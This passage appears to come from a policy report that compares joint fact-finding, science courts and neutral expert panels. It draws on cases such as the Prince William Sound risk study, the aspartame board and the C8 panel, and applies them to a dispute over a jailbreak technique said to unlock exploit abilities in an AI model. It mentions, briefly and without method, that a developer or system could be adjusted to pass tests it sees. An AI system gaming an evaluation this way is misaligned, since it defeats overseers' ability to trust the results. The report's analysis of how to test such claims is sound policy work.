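The committee reviewed results every month, and its members caught mistakes, such as traffic rules that the programmers had entered wrongly. The model attributed only about 15% of expected accidents to groundings in two narrow passages, which local people had thought would be the most likely accidents. Collisions in and near the port made up 60%, mostly with fishing boats too small to pierce a tanker's hull. The escort tugs were also a danger, because a tug returning to port could hit an outbound tanker hard enough to spill oil. Closing the sound more often in bad weather would have increased risk by causing congestion.

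All parties accepted the findings and published the report as their own. For research he published in 1999, the policy scholar George Busenberg, whom Merrick and colleagues quote, interviewed ten participants, and all ten agreed that the committee had come to understand the technical side of maritime risk better. The industry stationed an ocean rescue tug in the sound in 1997. The escort operator changed its routines to keep tugs away from tankers and put a second person on each tug's bridge. The Coast Guard began managing encounters between tankers and fishing boats, and the International Maritime Organization approved a tanker route with fewer turns. The companies also ordered two powerful new tugs, for which the operator invested $30 million, although the study had found the existing tugs adequate for the passage in question.

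The basic duty to escort tankers came from political pressure, and the joint study improved how people carried it out. PWSRCAC's *Chronology of Prevention and Response Tugs* traces the duty to provisions written largely by the citizens who were then founding the council and added to a bill in Congress in September 1989. The resulting federal rule, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Escort Vessels for Certain Tankers* (1994), took effect before the steering committee existed.

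The participants had also asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, to review the work. The council praised the study's ambition but concluded that it lacked the scientific rigour needed to compare alternative measures. Outsiders could not see the companies' data. The consultants had argued that three different models gave similar results, but all three used the same inputs and assumptions, so their results were bound to be similar. The report contained almost no analysis of uncertainty. Merrick and colleagues concede this was a drawback and blame a lack of time and money. The consultants also defended assumptions by pointing out that the steering committee had approved them, but the reviewers wrote that "the agreement of the steering committee does not provide scientific credibility."

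Merrick and colleagues estimate that safety measures had already cut accidents by 75% since 1989 and that the study's recommendations cut the remainder by 68%, for a total reduction of 92% (1 − 0.25 × 0.32). But the database of actual accidents held only two, a grounding and a collision with ice. If accidents happen independently and two is the true average for a period of that length, the chance of an equally long period without any accident would be e^−2, or about 14%, even with no improvement. An accident-free record afterwards would therefore be weak evidence for the claimed reduction.

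Merrick and colleagues reply that the collaboration created the kind of trust in the results that statistical validation normally provides. This is only partly convincing. People who sail in the sound can tell when a simulated ship breaks a traffic rule, so their approval is good evidence that the simulation was realistic. It adds little support for the collision probabilities, because almost nobody has seen such a collision and the sailors would not notice if a figure were too high by a factor of three. The council seems to have understood the difference. Devens writes that it wanted every change tested in practice after its introduction, and the council later recommended a new or updated study in its *Prince William Sound Risk Assessment Overview* (2005).

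### San Francisquito Creek

*San Francisquito Creek* (Rofougaran and Karl, 2005), a report for the US Geological Survey (USGS), examines a dispute in which agencies and communities commissioned many studies, but the parties did not use them to settle anything. Residents disagreed about how to prevent floods and restore habitat along the creek, which runs for 14 miles through five California municipalities, some very rich and some poor. The creek flooded in 1998, causing $28 million in damage. It also has the last steelhead trout run in the southern part of San Francisco Bay, and a dam from 1892 whose reservoir will fill with sediment within 15 to 40 years.

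Rofougaran and Karl attribute much of this to the lack of a process for seeking agreement. When each side can hire its own scientists, they argue, every result looks like an attempt to win the dispute, and opponents look for ways to discredit it. People who have helped to design a study are more likely to accept it, even when it is inconclusive, because they can see why it was inconclusive. From 2000 to 2004 the USGS tried a different approach, with a steering committee of four citizens and one scientist. Citizens and scientists decided together to establish first how much sediment moved through the watershed, since this affected flooding, fish and the future of the dam.

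The diagnosis is plausible, but the case cannot confirm it. Rofougaran and Karl call joint fact-finding a working hypothesis. They also report that the communities held different values, and a sediment study cannot settle how much flood risk a town should accept to protect trout. By contrast, the parties on the Guadalupe River, also in Santa Clara County, ratified an agreement 13 months after forming their group. But they had an approved federal project to adjust and a lawsuit to avoid, and either may have mattered as much as the procedure.

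### What comparative research can establish

The best-known comparison of procedures is *Consensual Procedures and the Role of Science in Public Decision Making* (1988), in which the planning scholar Connie Ozawa studied three disputes. A mediated dialogue clarified why experts disagreed about the health risks of a proposed waste incinerator in New York City. EPA and the interested parties built a technical consensus as the basis for a rule on federal emission limits for wood-burning stoves. The parties to a lawsuit over fishing rights in the Great Lakes negotiated although the science remained uncertain. Ozawa concluded that such procedures can make technical evidence from every side more credible and can bring in people who could not otherwise use scientific expertise.

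Ozawa's comparison is weaker than it sounds because she imagined how each dispute would have gone under conventional procedures. She did not use similar disputes that agencies or courts had handled that way, because good matches are hard to find and it is hard to prove that the procedure caused the difference. An imagined alternative can explain a mechanism, but it cannot show how often it works. She also selected cases that fitted her view of how science should enter decisions, and hoped at the outset that they would prove better. Susskind supervised the thesis. Ozawa was candid about most of this and called the work exploratory.

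Ozawa's advice on when to take part is more cautious than her general conclusions. She says the decision depends on a party's own expertise, access to data, deadlines, political aims and what it expects to get without an agreement. In her later book, *Recasting Science* (1991), she adds that conventional procedures favour some groups, which may lose their advantage under a new one. A company that expects to win in court has little reason to help design a neutral study. This fits well with the Alaskan and Californian cases, where the stronger parties took part because of a coming law and a threatened lawsuit.

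Later work has not established whether joint fact-finding produces more accurate findings than the alternatives. Weible (2008) compares three uses of expert information in collaborative and adversarial settings: to solve a problem, to learn and to win a political fight. His article ends with propositions for others to test. Advocates, mediators and participants wrote most of the accounts of individual cases. These accounts give good evidence that joint fact-finding can produce agreement and cooperation, but much weaker evidence that its findings are more accurate.

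### Objections

Joint studies are often slow. The Alaskan risk study took eighteen months, far longer than the whole Fable 5 dispute and long enough for an AI developer to replace a disputed model several times. They can go faster when the question is narrow and the evidence already exists. The Californian water panel met for one day to settle its questions, deliberated for two and a half days, and produced a report that all five members had helped to shape. But a mediator had spent time beforehand getting agreement on the terms and the candidates, and the panel collected no new data. A joint study of a jailbreak could finish in days only if the parties had agreed on the participants and ground rules before the jailbreak appeared.

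Unequal resources are a problem because, as Ozawa observes, parties with more money tend to have better access to experts. The usual remedy is to pay for the weaker side's expertise. On the Guadalupe River, the project's sponsors paid for the mediators and an environmental consultant, who by agreement answered to the whole group. The Alaskan council could hire consultants and run its own research, which Devens considers one of its most important differences from other advisory bodies, but it has to renegotiate its funding with Alyeska every three years. In AI disputes, the government may be the weaker side, since CAISI's budget is tiny compared with the resources of the companies it examines.

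The better-funded side can capture a joint study without anyone distorting a result. In the Alaskan study, the companies supplied the failure records and helped to provide the mariners whose judgements filled the gaps. Three DNV employees supplied the estimates behind one of the other models. The consultants insist that nobody pressed them to change findings merely because committee members disagreed, and some findings cost the industry money. But the National Research Council could not tell whether the committee had altered the list of recommended measures, and noted that some proposals had disappeared from the list. It proposed that the committee set goals, monitor them and help to gather information, while an independent team did the analysis.

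Karl and colleagues want the parties to be much more involved in the work than that. The two views are easier to reconcile if the parties take part before and after the analysis but not during it. They would first agree on the questions, the data and what each possible result would mean. They would then leave the experts alone until the findings are fixed, and discuss the interpretation afterward. This would lose some of the error-checking that helped in Alaska, so the experts would need to let the parties check factual inputs, such as the traffic rules, early on.

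Joint fact-finding is harder with parties who gain from delay. Ozawa notes that the tobacco industry's research council awarded 744 grants worth $64 million between 1954 and 1980, while the industry argued that statistics could not prove that smoking caused disease. A joint procedure gives such a party new ways to stall, since it can object to experts, reopen questions and ask for further study. When the Alaskan council asked Alyeska to capture harmful vapours at its terminal, the company said it would act only if someone traced a health risk to the terminal or the law required it. Nearly three years later, the two sides had agreed in principle on a second study, this time a joint one, of how much benzene came from loading tankers. Alyeska then announced that it would install the controls anyway, with federal regulations expected the following year. The prospect of regulation probably did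 more than another study would have. A regulator can create similar pressure by setting a deadline and saying in advance what it will do if the study is not finished.

Joint fact-finding may also lose the benefits of rival studies. In *Adversarial Science*, Knudsen (2023) defends research done for litigation. She points out that government trustees and corporate defendants both fund intensive studies after oil spills, and that these studies are vital for understanding the long-term effects of toxic exposure. Rival teams also tend to make different assumptions, so comparing their results can show how much the assumptions matter. Comparing the three Alaskan models could not show this because they used the same inputs. If there is enough money, the parties could agree on one question and one set of data but have two teams analyse the data separately.

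### When one party owns the object of study

An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its systems. Unless a regulator has legal powers to compel the developer, it needs the developer's consent for almost every step of a joint study. More evidence was available from other sources in the San Francisquito Creek and Prince William Sound studies. Anyone could measure the creek's sediment. In Prince William Sound, the companies held the failure records, but the Coast Guard tracked the tankers and public buoys recorded the weather.

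This ownership first affects how the parties frame questions. A developer that has already run hundreds of internal tests can guess which questions will produce reassuring answers, but the regulator cannot. When the Maine coalition argued about its question, nobody knew the result. To get closer to that position, an AI developer and any government that had secretly tested the model would both have to disclose their existing tests before the negotiation began.

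The system being tested can also change during the study. The Alaskan consultants could model one year's ships and traffic rules, but a developer can retrain a filter overnight, and should be free to do so if the public is at risk. The testers would then need a preserved copy of the original system. Without one, their findings would describe a product that no longer existed, and the parties could still disagree about whether the original had been dangerous. If the testers work through the developer's servers, the developer may also see every test as it arrives and could adjust the system to pass.

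Secrecy is the hardest issue to negotiate. The Alaskan companies shared confidential information on the condition that the council's four representatives kept some of it from the public and the rest of the council. Residents criticised the arrangement, but Devens defends it as better than not taking part. An AI developer could reasonably demand similar terms, because details of a working jailbreak help attackers. But the public and most independent scientists would then have to trust a handful of people. The National Research Council's complaint about inaccessible data would apply more strongly, because outsiders could not expect the same result if they repeated the study on another model.

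A contract and a federal law guaranteed the Alaskan council access to the terminal, so it did not have to ask each time a dispute arose. UK AISI has no comparable guarantee, which is why it could lose access to new American models in September 2026.

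## The science court

In a science court, expert advocates would dispute the facts before scientist judges, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to others. Unlike joint fact-finding, this would not require opponents to cooperate on a study. Nobody has held a full-scale science court, though the plan reached the White House in 1976 and a state governor then offered a hearing to farmers who were fighting a power line. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also ran a similar body, a board of three scientists that blocked the sweetener aspartame until the agency's head reversed the board's ruling nine months later.

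Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed an industrial research laboratory, published the idea of a science court in 1967. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz was worried about "mixed decisions", which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on politics or morals. Governments usually took such questions to advisory committees, whose members often arrived with fixed opinions and were not publicly accountable. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination so each side could expose weaknesses in the other's case.

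He also saw that it would be hard to find judges who were both knowledgeable and open-minded, because people who know a subject deeply have usually made up their minds about it. He proposed taking judges from neighbouring fields. For a dispute about a jailbreak, these might be a statistician and someone who tests the security of payment systems.

### The 1976 procedure

The Ford administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz to work out the details. One member was Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had published a similar proposal in 1973. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls that Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgement". The catchier "science court" came from a journalist's snide article and reminded people of Galileo's trial.

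The procedure would start with a policy issue that depended on disputed science. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as an agency chooses contractors. Scientific agencies would jointly select the judges, and a neutral referee would manage the exchange between the sides. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation to pay for the first case.

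Each side would then list the facts it relied on, leaving out any policy preferences. The referee would pass the list to the other side, which could accept or challenge each statement, and the referee would try to mediate any disagreements. Mazur considers this step the task force's most important addition to the earlier plans, because a list of agreed facts is useful even if no hearing follows.

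Only the challenged statements would go to a public hearing, where the advocates would question each other. The judges would then publish the accepted statements, their rulings on the challenged ones, and a list of points they could not settle with existing knowledge. They would not recommend what the government should do (Kantrowitz, *Science Court Experiment*, 1977).

In September 1976 some 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed one too. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later blamed politicians and scientists in Washington, who he believed did not want an institution they might be unable to control.

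### Wording an AI claim for a hearing

The referee's hardest task would be to get both sides to state claims that evidence could count against. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, describe how experts avoid this, often without meaning to. Nobody can prove that an effect never occurs, so an expert who writes that something "can" cause harm cannot be refuted. "Probably" sets no standard, and "up to 20 percent" covers even the smallest effect. Even "significantly" can mislead, because by convention a result that chance would produce 4% of the time counts as significant and one that it would produce 6% of the time does not.

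The dispute over Fable 5 invites the same mistakes. The last wording in this table is close to what Anthropic actually claimed.

| Wording | Why judges would struggle to rule on it |
| --- | --- |
| The technique can unlock Mythos-level abilities in Fable 5 | Anthropic could refute it only by proving that no attempt will ever succeed |
| The technique is likely to help attackers | Nobody has said how much help, or how often, counts as likely |
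| The technique works on up to 20% of serious flaws | One success anywhere would be enough to sustain it |
| The technique exposes no abilities unique to Mythos 5 | Officials could refute it with one example, but no number of failed attempts would prove it |

A version that judges could rule on might read:

> When testers apply the technique in Amazon's report to Fable 5, with the filters it had on 9 June 2026, and make up to 20 attempts per flaw, they get a working exploit for more than 10% of the software flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and Opus 4.8 cannot.

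This specifies the version of the system, the technique, the effort, the result that counts and the comparison with a weaker model. The 20 attempts and the 10% are illustrations, and the parties would have to agree on the actual numbers. They would also need a collection of suitable flaws to sample from at random.

Suppose the sample has 40 flaws. If the true share were exactly 10%, testers would expect about four successes. They would see no successes only 1.5% of the time (0.9^40), so that result would be good evidence against the claim. They would see eight or more about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence for it. One to seven successes would leave the claim undecided by the usual 5% standard. With 200 flaws, the undecided range narrows to between 13 and 27 successes, or 6.5% to 13.5%, but there may not be 200 flaws that fit the description. Even a well-worded claim can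 therefore fall into the judges' third category, for claims that existing knowledge can't settle.

### The offer in Minnesota

The best-known attempt to hold a science court concerned a high-voltage line across farmland in western Minnesota. Opponents said its electric fields would harm people's health. A state environmental council held hearings, rejected the health claims and let construction proceed, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment. Someone shot and injured a guard, and county sheriffs said they could not keep control.

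Minnesota's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court in early 1977. A small grant paid for a mediator to negotiate terms with the utilities and the opponents, but by the spring of 1978 the talks had failed.

The opponents were open to a hearing. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a protest newsletter from December 1977 with articles calling for a science court together with a moratorium on construction. The moratorium made sense because without one the judges might have ruled after the towers were standing. But the utilities had already won before the regulator and the courts, so they had little reason to stop building while scientists reopened the health question. A court limited to facts would also have ignored much of what angered the farmers. Mazur and colleagues list objections to the forced purchase of land, the utilities' motives and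 the conduct of elected officials, and no finding about electric fields could have answered these.

The protests failed and the utilities finished the line, as Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who wrote a book about the dispute, told the Chicago radio station WFMT. Critics treated the episode as proof that the science court could not work. One of the most prominent critics, the physicist Barry Casper, also took part in the fight. He and the protester Alice Tripp ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary and took 20% of the vote, according to Tripp's *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980).

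Kantrowitz replied that Minnesota had only threatened to use a science court, and the episode indeed did not test whether scientist judges would get the facts right. It does show that agreeing on a hearing is hard once the authorities have decided and the losing side is protesting in the fields, particularly when there is no rule about what happens in the meantime. Anthropic and the government faced a similar problem in June 2026, except that the government had already stopped the activity in dispute.

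Kantrowitz also pointed to two successes. He said the prospect of a science court had brought experts together on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their advice. In his second example, the forerunner of the US Energy Department had used the procedure to compare fusion reactor designs. Both accounts come from the idea's chief promoter, and nobody held a hearing in the X-ray case.

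### Mazur's trials without judges

Mazur tried out the referee's role in a separate power-line dispute in New York State. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, warned of health hazards, and four other experts disagreed. The two sides had testified in the same hearings, but from 1974 to 1977 they had almost no direct contact. Mazur wrote to all six and asked for a list of disputed facts.

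Becker and Marino first claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in humans, that the lines were likely to do so, and that nobody could show these effects to be harmless. Their opponents called these claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino had also said that one opponent thought such effects were impossible. He told Mazur he had never held that view, so the point was no longer in dispute.

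The revised list was much better. It predicted that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would differ from an unexposed group in growth, stress, heart and nerve function, and behaviour. For each it named indicators such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to dispute. A third still thought it nearly impossible to judge and wanted a closed list of indicators, since otherwise Becker and Marino could answer every negative result by proposing another indicator. AI developers and regulators would also need a closed list, because testers can always think of another prompt.

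Mazur then tried to arrange a debate, but the experts who considered the lines safe refused. One feared that an untried court might "go wrong", and another feared that it would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Marino and Becker later helped Mazur write up the exercise, which may have biased the account, although Mazur says he acted independently of them during the exercise.

Kantrowitz ran a few hearings of his own at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the chemicals that leaked into the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State and on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. From all these trials, Mazur concluded that opposing experts disagree about less than they think. Nobody could resolve the few points still in dispute at the end, usually for lack of data. Judges would only have reported that these questions had no answer yet, so Mazur decided that the procedure could replace them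 with a referee and two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts.

This argument rests on a handful of university exercises, and Mazur assumed, without testing it, that judges would have found the remaining questions unanswerable. It also depends on how long new data take to collect. An epidemiologist might need years to compare people living near a power line with people elsewhere, while testers with access to Fable 5 could run the 40-flaw experiment in days. A panel could therefore be useful in AI disputes if it had the power to order a test and then rule on the result.

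### The aspartame board

In July 1974 the FDA approved aspartame, a sweetener made by the drug company G. D. Searle. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage the brain, objected, as did the consumer lawyer James Turner. They had a legal right to request a formal evidentiary hearing but gave it up in exchange for a Public Board of Inquiry, a new procedure in which three outside scientists would hear the case. Searle agreed to delay sales.

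The hearing took place more than five years later, mainly because the FDA found some of Searle's animal studies questionable and suspended the approval. The agency audited three key studies, and outside pathologists audited twelve. They found discrepancies, but none that they thought undermined the results.

FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the commissioner's final decision, reports that Olney, Searle and the agency's food bureau all nominated candidates for the board, and that the acting commissioner picked a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980 and ruled on 1 October. Unlike Kantrowitz's judges, its members also had to answer the policy question of whether to allow aspartame in food.

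They dismissed the fear that aspartame's amino acids would cause brain damage. A 60-kilogram adult would have to take about 600 tablets, or drink 24 litres of sweetened beverage, in one sitting to reach even the lower danger level that applies in pregnancy. The commissioner adopted this finding, so the hearing largely settled one of the two main questions.

The other question was whether aspartame caused brain tumours in rats, and the board thought Searle's studies could not rule this out. The answer depended largely on how often untreated rats of this kind develop brain tumours. The board relied heavily on published studies with rates of 0.09%, 0.6% and 0.7%. In Searle's studies, 7 of 356 untreated rats had tumours, or about 2%. If the true rate were 0.7%, a group that size would have two or three rats with tumours on average, and seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. On those figures,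 something was wrong with the comparison group. The board withdrew the approval until Searle had done further animal tests.

In July 1981 a new commissioner reversed this part of the ruling. He gave more weight to data from the National Cancer Institute, which had found tumours in 8 of 368 (2.2%) untreated rats of the same strain from the same supplier. Compared with that figure, the tumour rate in Searle's rats looked normal. He argued that pathologists miss real tumours more often than they report false ones, so the higher rates were more credible. The board had also seen signs of a dose effect in one study, but he thought these depended largely on a single unusual tumour. He also cited a new Japanese study, which the board had never seen, in another strain of rat.

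The commissioner's argument about the comparison group is persuasive, since the institute's rats were a closer match. But UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) reported that three statisticians on his own six-member advisory team thought Searle had not proved the product safe. One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. The FDA's later reviews favour the commissioner's conclusion. The agency's timeline lists a 2006 study of more than 500,000 people and a 2007 review that left its view unchanged. However, later data cannot show that the evidence available in 1981 was sufficient.

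The legal standard mattered as much as the biology. Searle had to establish a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, so any real doubt counted against it. Under such a rule, a board that says "we cannot tell" in effect keeps the product off the market. If the agency had instead had to prove danger, the same finding would have let Searle sell the product. The parties to an AI dispute would need to know which side had the burden of proof to interpret an inconclusive finding.

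The FDA commissioner can still convene a public board of inquiry whenever this seems to be in the public interest, under the rules in eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979).

### Objections and replies

Many critics said that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. Barry Casper argued that choosing the significant questions requires political judgement. Mazur answered that a court need only remove blatant policy preferences and can keep values that all sides share. Experts could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made residents ill without deciding what anyone owed them. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* makes the same distinction for missile defence, where a court could judge whether a shield in space was technically feasible but not whether the country should deploy one.

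Mazur is right that once somebody has defined a question of fact, experts can usually answer it without settling the policy. But how the question is defined can largely decide who wins. In the Fable 5 example, Anthropic would prefer a threshold of 10% and officials might want 1%, and no experiment can determine which is correct. Judges could avoid part of the problem by reporting the measured share with its margin of error instead of answering yes or no.

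Critics also objected to the courtroom format. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversary procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because it is designed for fairness between the parties. Others said that advocates care more about winning, and that the process costs too much. Kantrowitz answered that experts also bring their biases to committees, where nobody cross-examines them. Mazur's correspondence with the power-line experts partly supports Kantrowitz, since hostile criticism made Becker and Marino replace untestable claims with much better ones. But the university hearings were conducted politely, like seminars, and little was at stake in them.

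The developer's control of the evidence would also weaken cross-examination, because officials cannot ask about an internal test they have never heard of. Real courts deal with this by making parties hand over documents before trial, and a science court for AI would need a similar power. Some researchers have since tried a less combative approach, in which opponents design a test together.

Critics also feared that a verdict would convey more certainty than the evidence allowed. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin expected readers to overlook the judges' qualifications. The task force had tried to prevent this by letting judges declare a question unanswerable, but the aspartame case suggests that Nelkin's concern was reasonable. The board asked for more tests before approval, and seven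 years later UPI described this as a 3–0 vote to ban the product. However, the ruling did not silence anyone, and the commissioner overturned it within a year.

A more practical difficulty, in Mazur's experience, is getting both sides to take part. In every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to participate, and the winning side had to be pushed. The government would have had little to gain from a hearing in the Fable 5 dispute because its order was already in force. The FDA's board could meet because the law already gave the objectors a claim to a hearing, so Searle and the agency could not wait for them to give up.

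### Later versions

Most later proposals moved the idea into ordinary courts. In 1981 the law professors William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested juries of college graduates or panels of expert judges for complex cases. Later that decade Troyen Brennan proposed an expert panel for lawsuits over hazardous substances. Both proposals attracted far less attention than Kantrowitz's.

Jurs wants a permanent federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction whose judges have scientific or technical training. He argues that the need has grown since 1993, when the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of expert testimony themselves instead of asking whether the field accepted it. Studies suggest that many judges lack the skills to do this. Judges can appoint neutral experts, but Jurs wants the expertise on the bench. He also cites the success of specialised courts, such as the one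 that has heard patent appeals since 1982. His court would take cases with new or complex science, assign them to judges from the relevant field where possible, and rely less on opposing experts hired by the parties. Higher courts could correct its errors, a safeguard that Kantrowitz's temporary panels lacked.

Jurs's court would be of limited use in a dispute between an AI developer and a federal regulator. He bases its jurisdiction on lawsuits between citizens of different states, which would normally exclude a company's challenge to a federal order. Its judges would also decide whole cases, so the parties would already be in litigation before anyone examined the facts.

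The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would instead let the public decide. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she rejects Kantrowitz's division between facts and values and calls his court elitist. In her version, scientists on two sides of a policy question, such as whether to have a strict lockdown, would present their views and question each other. A randomly selected jury of citizens would then choose one of the two policies. She thinks such a hearing would have helped early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when American officials unanimously advised against masks and then struggled to win the public's trust when they reversed that advice.

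Pamuk's jury has a better claim than three scientists to decide how much risk is acceptable. It is less suited to deciding whether a technique works on 10% of flaws, and she concedes that jurors would need more scientific literacy than many people have. Both her court and Kantrowitz's depend on open argument, so neither could easily hear a case about a working jailbreak, whose details have to stay secret.

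Nobody appears to have proposed a science court for disputed AI claims in 2025 or 2026. The nearest proposals have other purposes. One in Lawfare would have AI developers set up internal courts to interpret ambiguous rules for their models, but these courts would not settle what a model can do. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* offers a closer model, the federal commission that hears workplace safety disputes between employers and the Labor Department. There, a government agency and a company appear before a specialised tribunal, but the commission decides whole legal cases. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggest that policymakers treat expert disagreement about AI risks as a reason to produce evidence faster. That would help with the data shortage that Mazur repeatedly encountered, but the parties would still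 need someone they both accepted to interpret the new evidence.

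## Neutral experts appointed by courts or by both parties

A neutral panel consists of a few experts with no stake in the dispute, appointed by a court or by both parties to answer a set question. American courts have used such panels in lawsuits over whether a chemical or a medical device made people ill. The experts read the studies themselves and sometimes collect new data, so the answer depends less on which side hired the better advocate.

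To settle a dispute, a panel should have good members and a closed question, with the possible answers listed in advance. The parties or the judge should also set the standard of proof (how sure the panel must be before it answers yes) and the legal consequences of each answer. DuPont and its neighbours in West Virginia and Ohio agreed on the question, the standard of proof and the consequences before their panel began work. In the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed the panel, and nobody had promised to accept its answer.

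### The C8 Science Panel

C8, or PFOA, is a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia. From the 1950s the company released it into the air, landfills and the Ohio River, and it reached the drinking water. Residents sued in 2001, and a court let nearly 80,000 people proceed as a group. The federal appeals judge Stranch (2022) recounts in *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* that DuPont had learned in the 1960s that the chemical was toxic to animals and by the late 1980s considered it a possible human carcinogen. But nobody had studied its effects on a population this large.

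The two sides reached a $107 million settlement in November 2004, and a state judge approved it in February 2005. DuPont agreed to pay for water treatment and for a study by three epidemiologists chosen by both sides. Their lawyers interviewed candidates and chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Mount Sinai in New York and Kyle Steenland of Emory University in Atlanta. *The C8 Science Panel*, by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, one of the residents' law firms, explains that the lawyers chose them for their experience in running environmental health studies. Specialists in PFOA would have been harder to find, because some might have worked for its manufacturers.

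For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" to PFOA, which the settlement defined as a link that was more likely than not among members of the group, on the weight of the available scientific evidence. If the panel found one, residents with that disease could sue for damages, and DuPont promised not to contest "general causation", meaning that PFOA can cause the disease. The company could still dispute "specific causation", meaning that PFOA had caused the disease in a particular person. If the panel found no probable link, the settlement would permanently bar every resident from suing over that disease. Residents agreed not to sue until the panel decided, and the settlement kept the legal time limits for suing from running out, according to Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler's *Class Action Settlement Documents*.

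The panel's most important data came from a health survey of the residents. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) reports that a company set up for the purpose opened temporary offices in the six water districts and enrolled 69,030 people in 13 months. Participants received $150 for completing a questionnaire and $250 for giving blood. Their typical PFOA level was 32.9 nanograms per millilitre, several times the US median of about 5. The organisers checked 18 kinds of reported diagnosis against medical records and sent duplicate blood samples to a second laboratory. For the first four months, the second laboratory's results differed from the main laboratory's by about 30%. The main laboratory had a calibration problem and had to retest about 25,000 samples using frozen blood. Several of the paper's authors ran the survey or sat on the panel, but they describe this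 error openly.

Survey participants did not have to take part in the panel's later research. About 74% of those aged 20 or over, or 40,145 people, agreed to share their information with the panel, according to *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects*. The panel recruited a group for further study from these people and added workers from the plant.

The panel took seven years to complete its work. In 2011 and 2012 it announced probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, diagnosed high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia. It found no probable link with about 50 others.

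### Disputes over the standard and the promise

In January 2010, five years into the work, Fletcher asked the parties what "probable link" meant. The residents' lawyer, Bilott (2010), replied that the panel was standing in for a jury and should find a probable link if the evidence favored one even slightly, by 50.1% to 49.9%. He warned against the much stricter standard that scientists usually apply, often expressed as 95% confidence.

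Bilott had a strong case on the wording, but the two percentages measure different things. A test at the 95% level limits how often chance would produce a false alarm. "More likely than not" concerns the probability that the link is real, which also depends on how plausible the link was before the study. Suppose a result is twice as likely if PFOA causes a disease as if it does not. An expert who initially put the probability of a link at 50% should raise it to about 67%, which meets the standard, while one who started at 10% should raise it to only about 18% (0.2 / 1.1). The settlement set the threshold but not the starting probability, so two careful experts could apply it to the same study and disagree.

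The rule also meant that missing evidence counted against the residents. If a disease normally strikes one person in 100,000 each year, about five cases would be expected among 69,030 people in seven years, and about ten if PFOA doubled the risk. Researchers using the usual 5% significance test would miss such a doubling about half the time. The panel had other evidence, but for rare diseases "no probable link" could easily mean that there were too few cases to tell. Residents with those diseases lost their claims even if later research established a link.

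After the findings, about 3,500 residents sued. DuPont then argued that the panel had found higher risks only among the most exposed people, and that each plaintiff should have to show a large enough dose. This was scientifically reasonable, since a chemical can be harmful at one dose and harmless at another. But the settlement referred to a link among members of the group, without dividing them by dose, and the trial judge held DuPont to that wording. Letting one side reopen findings it disliked would have allowed the other side to do the same. When DuPont appealed, a judge asked what would stop some 75,000 excluded residents from suing based on another study if the company won, according to Insurance Journal's *Fate of DuPont Chemical Lawsuits Rests on Wording in 2004 Pact* (2016).

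The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned the appeals court that reading the promise so broadly would discourage other companies from agreeing to such panels. It may have been right, but companies can address this by asking the panel a more precise question. DuPont, for example, could have asked in 2004 for separate findings for low and high exposure.

DuPont lost the first three trials, including one in a case it had chosen itself. In February 2017, before the appeals court ruled, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million, or roughly $189,000 each, while denying wrongdoing (JURIST, *DuPont and Chemours Co settle lawsuits relating to chemical leaks*, 2017). In one of the new cases that followed, a jury awarded $40 million to Travis Abbott, who had lost both testicles to cancer. The appeals court upheld the judgment in 2022 and enforced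 the promise again. In the same trial, the jury could not agree on the claim of a woman with kidney cancer. The panel had linked both cancers to PFOA, so DuPont's right to contest the cause of each person's illness still mattered.

### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, and many claimed that silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, managed more than 27,000 of the cases before trial. A manufacturer suggested a panel of neutral experts in 1994, but he declined because of the expense and the fast-changing science. He changed his mind in 1996 after the women's lawyers asked for a panel, fearing that judges around the country would otherwise appoint their own. By then the manufacturers opposed the idea.

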